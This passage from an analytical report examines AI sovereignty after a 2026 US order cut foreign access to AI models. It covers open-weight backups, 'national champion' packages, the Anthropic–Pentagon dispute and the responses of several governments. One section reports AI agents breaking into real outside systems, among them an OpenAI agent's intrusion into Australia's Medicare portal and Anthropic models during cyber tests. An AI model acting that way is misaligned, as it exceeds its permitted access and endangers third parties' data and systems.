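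Few other cases are documented. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. A foreign official might find Khan's case more alarming than the June order, even though that order affected everybody, because an order aimed at one foreign institution does not inconvenience Americans and could therefore last much longer.

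### What a downloaded model protects

A ministry that ran Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss on its own servers would have noticed nothing on 12 June, because it would have had its own copy of the weights. That protection is the same whichever country the model comes from.

| How the ministry gets its AI | What it could lose within hours | What it could lose over months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model on an American cloud | The model and any software that relies on it | The old price, or the version it has tested |
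| Closed American model in a local data centre | The model, if Washington orders the developer to withdraw it | The old price, new versions and new chips |
| American open-weight model on its own servers | Support from American companies | New versions and new chips |
| Chinese open-weight model on its own servers | Nothing | New Chinese versions and new American chips |
| Chinese developer's own online service | The model and any software that relies on it | The old price, or the version it has tested |

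The chips in the last column limit how independent a user of Chinese models can be. In its November rule, which requires licences for five countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security also said it would consider punishing countries that tolerate evasion. The penalties it listed were import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. All three could hurt a government that had never bought an American model if its data centres ran on Nvidia hardware, but it would have time to respond because the servers it already owned would keep working for years.

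New versions matter more for some jobs than for others. A model that summarises patient records well in 2026 will probably still do so in 2029. An old model is much less useful for defending a computer network, because attackers will have newer ones. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued in June that Europe was better off without Anthropic's models because of the security risks. Shamir disagrees, since companies and governments need the best models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. He says the EU got access to Mythos about two months after Anthropic began sharing it with American organisations. Open-weight models are a poor substitute for cyber defence because they lag behind in hacking ability.

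The ministry also needs people who can keep the system running. If the local firm that installed Qwen went bankrupt, the ministry would still have the model files but might have nobody who could repair the software that runs them. In a country with few engineers, the ministry may well be more likely to lose the service this way than through an order from Washington.

### Does official backing reassure a buyer?

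Foreign governments might see an American company that Washington promotes as a safer supplier. The US embassy has vouched for it, and American officials would be embarrassed if their own government then cut off the customer. A minister in the buying country would also know whom to call if there were a problem.

But the Commerce Department, which promotes the packages, also sent the June letter, and Lutnick supplied the official statements for both. The benefits Commerce offers with designation help a seller win a contract, but they don't include a promise to the buyer that the service will continue.

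Closeness to the government could also make a company less willing to refuse informal requests from officials, because refusing could put at risk the priority licences and federal loans it hopes for on its customers' behalf. There is little direct evidence of how buyers see this, partly because the "national champion" label comes from press reports.

Anthropic, the best test of whether American AI companies are arms of the state, is plainly not one. In February 2026 the Pentagon called it a "supply-chain risk" after it declined to provide a version of its model without safeguards against use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the company's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Nine months later, the Commerce Department designated two packages in which Anthropic is a partner. A foreign defence ministry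 could reasonably ask why it should buy from a supplier that the Pentagon has rejected.

The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

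That argument strongly supports the sovereignty objection. If a supplier's continuing control over a model is too risky for the Pentagon, a foreign government has at least as much reason to worry, because it has no legal authority over the company. The assurance Anthropic sought on surveillance concerned Americans, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), so it would have done little for foreign buyers, though some might admire the company for standing up to the military.

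Anthropic's independence didn't protect its foreign customers in June either. The company publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. A buyer worried about being cut off therefore has more reason to care which country's laws a company must follow than how well it gets on with the administration, and the "national champion" label doesn't change which laws apply.

### AI agents in other people's systems

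Governments must also decide whether to trust the companies themselves. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

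Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

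Both companies take part in the packages that Commerce designated in November, so these incidents evidently did not rule them out. The Australian case is uncomfortably similar to the situation of the fictional health ministry, which would be giving a supplier access to patient records. The delay is arguably worse than the breach, because a ministry cannot protect its patients from an intrusion it does not know about.

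Still, choosing Qwen would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, because an agent that misbehaves can reach any system connected to the internet, whether or not the system's owner is a customer. Chinese models also break rules, as Irregular found when it tested GLM-5.3. The incidents are a good reason to limit what any AI agent can do and to sign only contracts that require vendors to disclose incidents promptly, but a weaker reason to prefer one country's models.

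European regulators may formally examine how candid the companies have been. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents as soon as that month.

### What governments have said and bought

Foreign governments have said very little in public about the 33 packages. Reactions in Singapore and Malaysia after the designations concerned that day's chip rule and the diversion of chips. Most of what is known about governments' positions therefore predates the designations, and much of it comes from the weeks around the June cut-off.

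The European Union wants better access to American models but also wants to depend on them less. Two days after the order, Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". He also said the order showed why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, called Europe an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (APA, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026).

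Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, while Austria urged the EU to look into hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Europe has been slow to act. Shamir notes that the EU had scaled down its plans for AI "gigafactories" and repeatedly delayed its Cloud and AI Development Act, and The Decoder adds that the continent lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them.

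India's government responded to the cut-off by planning more infrastructure of its own. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down on Indigenous AI Infra Development*, citing a report in The Economic Times, says the government asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy. The existing IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion, and had assembled more than 38,000 GPUs. The next phase would add data centres so that more processing stays in India.

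In the wider Indian debate, Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, complained that Washington had suspended access "overnight, without notice" (IANS, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that others proposed a $5 billion annual fund or a move to open models. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) argues that trying to build a frontier model would waste money because India lacks the computing power and the chip industry. Yadav instead wants India to bargain with its market, which he ranks third for AI users and developers after the United States and China.

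Indian companies are already adopting American AI without waiting for the government to decide. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest technology firms, will give Claude to 50,000 employees and build products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies. If many of those products succeed, Indian institutions will depend more on American AI than they do now, whatever Niti Aayog recommends.

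Singapore is less concerned about where its technology comes from. Five days after the cut-off, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that countries should choose AI for what it can do rather than for its origin, according to AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026). She described sovereignty as the freedom to make smart choices. Consistent with this view, Singapore's national AI programme built a language model on Qwen, and its ministries are now negotiating for American chips. American companies can win customers in such a country, but they should expect to share them with Chinese developers.

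Gulf governments have bought the most and seem the least worried about dependence. In its November agreement with the U.S. Department of Commerce, which was separate from the 33 packages, Qatar accepted continuing American monitoring that many governments would consider intrusive. In return, it may receive 300,000 chips, nearly eight times as many as the IndiaAI Mission had assembled for India, which has several hundred times Qatar's population.

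None of these governments is trying to do without American technology, but they disagree about how much to rely on it. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the choice as building AI at home or "renting" it from neighbours. Reynolds (2026) reported his remarks from a conference in Montreal in *Build out artificial intelligence here or 'rent' from neighbours*.

### The American reply

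The American case is stronger than the June episode makes it look, because almost every country will have to depend on someone else for part of its AI. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts more than 60 national AI strategies, only a handful of which have dedicated funding for computing power. It argues that a country does better to manage its dependence than to build every layer itself.

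American officials say their packages can help ease concerns about dependence. When Kratsios presented the offer in New Delhi, he promised that no country would have to choose between buying American AI and developing its own, according to MeriTalk. A designated package can include local companies, and a National Champion Enterprise can supply the model for its own country. If NTT ran a system for a Japanese hospital group in a Japanese data centre, the patients' records could stay in Japan and Japanese engineers would learn to maintain it. After a dispute with Washington, Japan would still have the data centre and the engineers, who could load a different model onto the machines.

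Depending on Chinese suppliers is also risky. Beijing's new registration system and Alibaba's closed flagship model suggest that the supply of free Chinese model weights could shrink. If a country uses a Chinese company's online service, Beijing could cut off access, as Washington did with Fable 5.

A foreign customer can also see and contest American decisions more easily than Chinese ones. On the night of the June order, Anthropic published a detailed statement explaining why it thought the government was wrong, and newspapers later obtained Lutnick's letter. Anthropic has also won a court ruling against the government over how the Pentagon treated it. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek publicly criticizing the Chinese authorities or taking them to court. The American controls lasted less than three weeks, probably in part because they also hurt Americans and kept Anthropic's foreign staff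 from using the company's best models.

Shamir adds that the United States also depends on other countries. American developers need foreign customers, and the chip industry relies on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He suggests that Europe build data centres that American AI companies need, so that cutting Europe off becomes expensive for them. A reader who commented on his article pointed out that the June order applied to foreigners wherever they were, including inside American laboratories. An American company would therefore have to obey a similar order even if all its servers were in Europe. By the same reasoning, Austria's proposal would help little unless Anthropic also stopped being an American company.

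Local hosting therefore solves only part of the problem. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI on "sovereign" offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report concluded that these offers often leave countries dependent on American technology, giving them more control over where their systems are and whose jurisdiction applies, but not over the underlying technology. That may be enough for a ministry that mainly worries about the privacy of its records, but it does not help much against an order to withdraw the model.

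A careful buyer can deal with much of the remaining risk itself. The health ministry could use a closed American model every day, keep an open-weight model on its own servers as a backup, and build its software so that staff can switch between them in an afternoon. It would have to test the backup regularly, and the summaries might be somewhat worse during an interruption, but the hospitals would keep working. This arrangement would let an American company win the contract, although the strongest backup would currently probably be Chinese.
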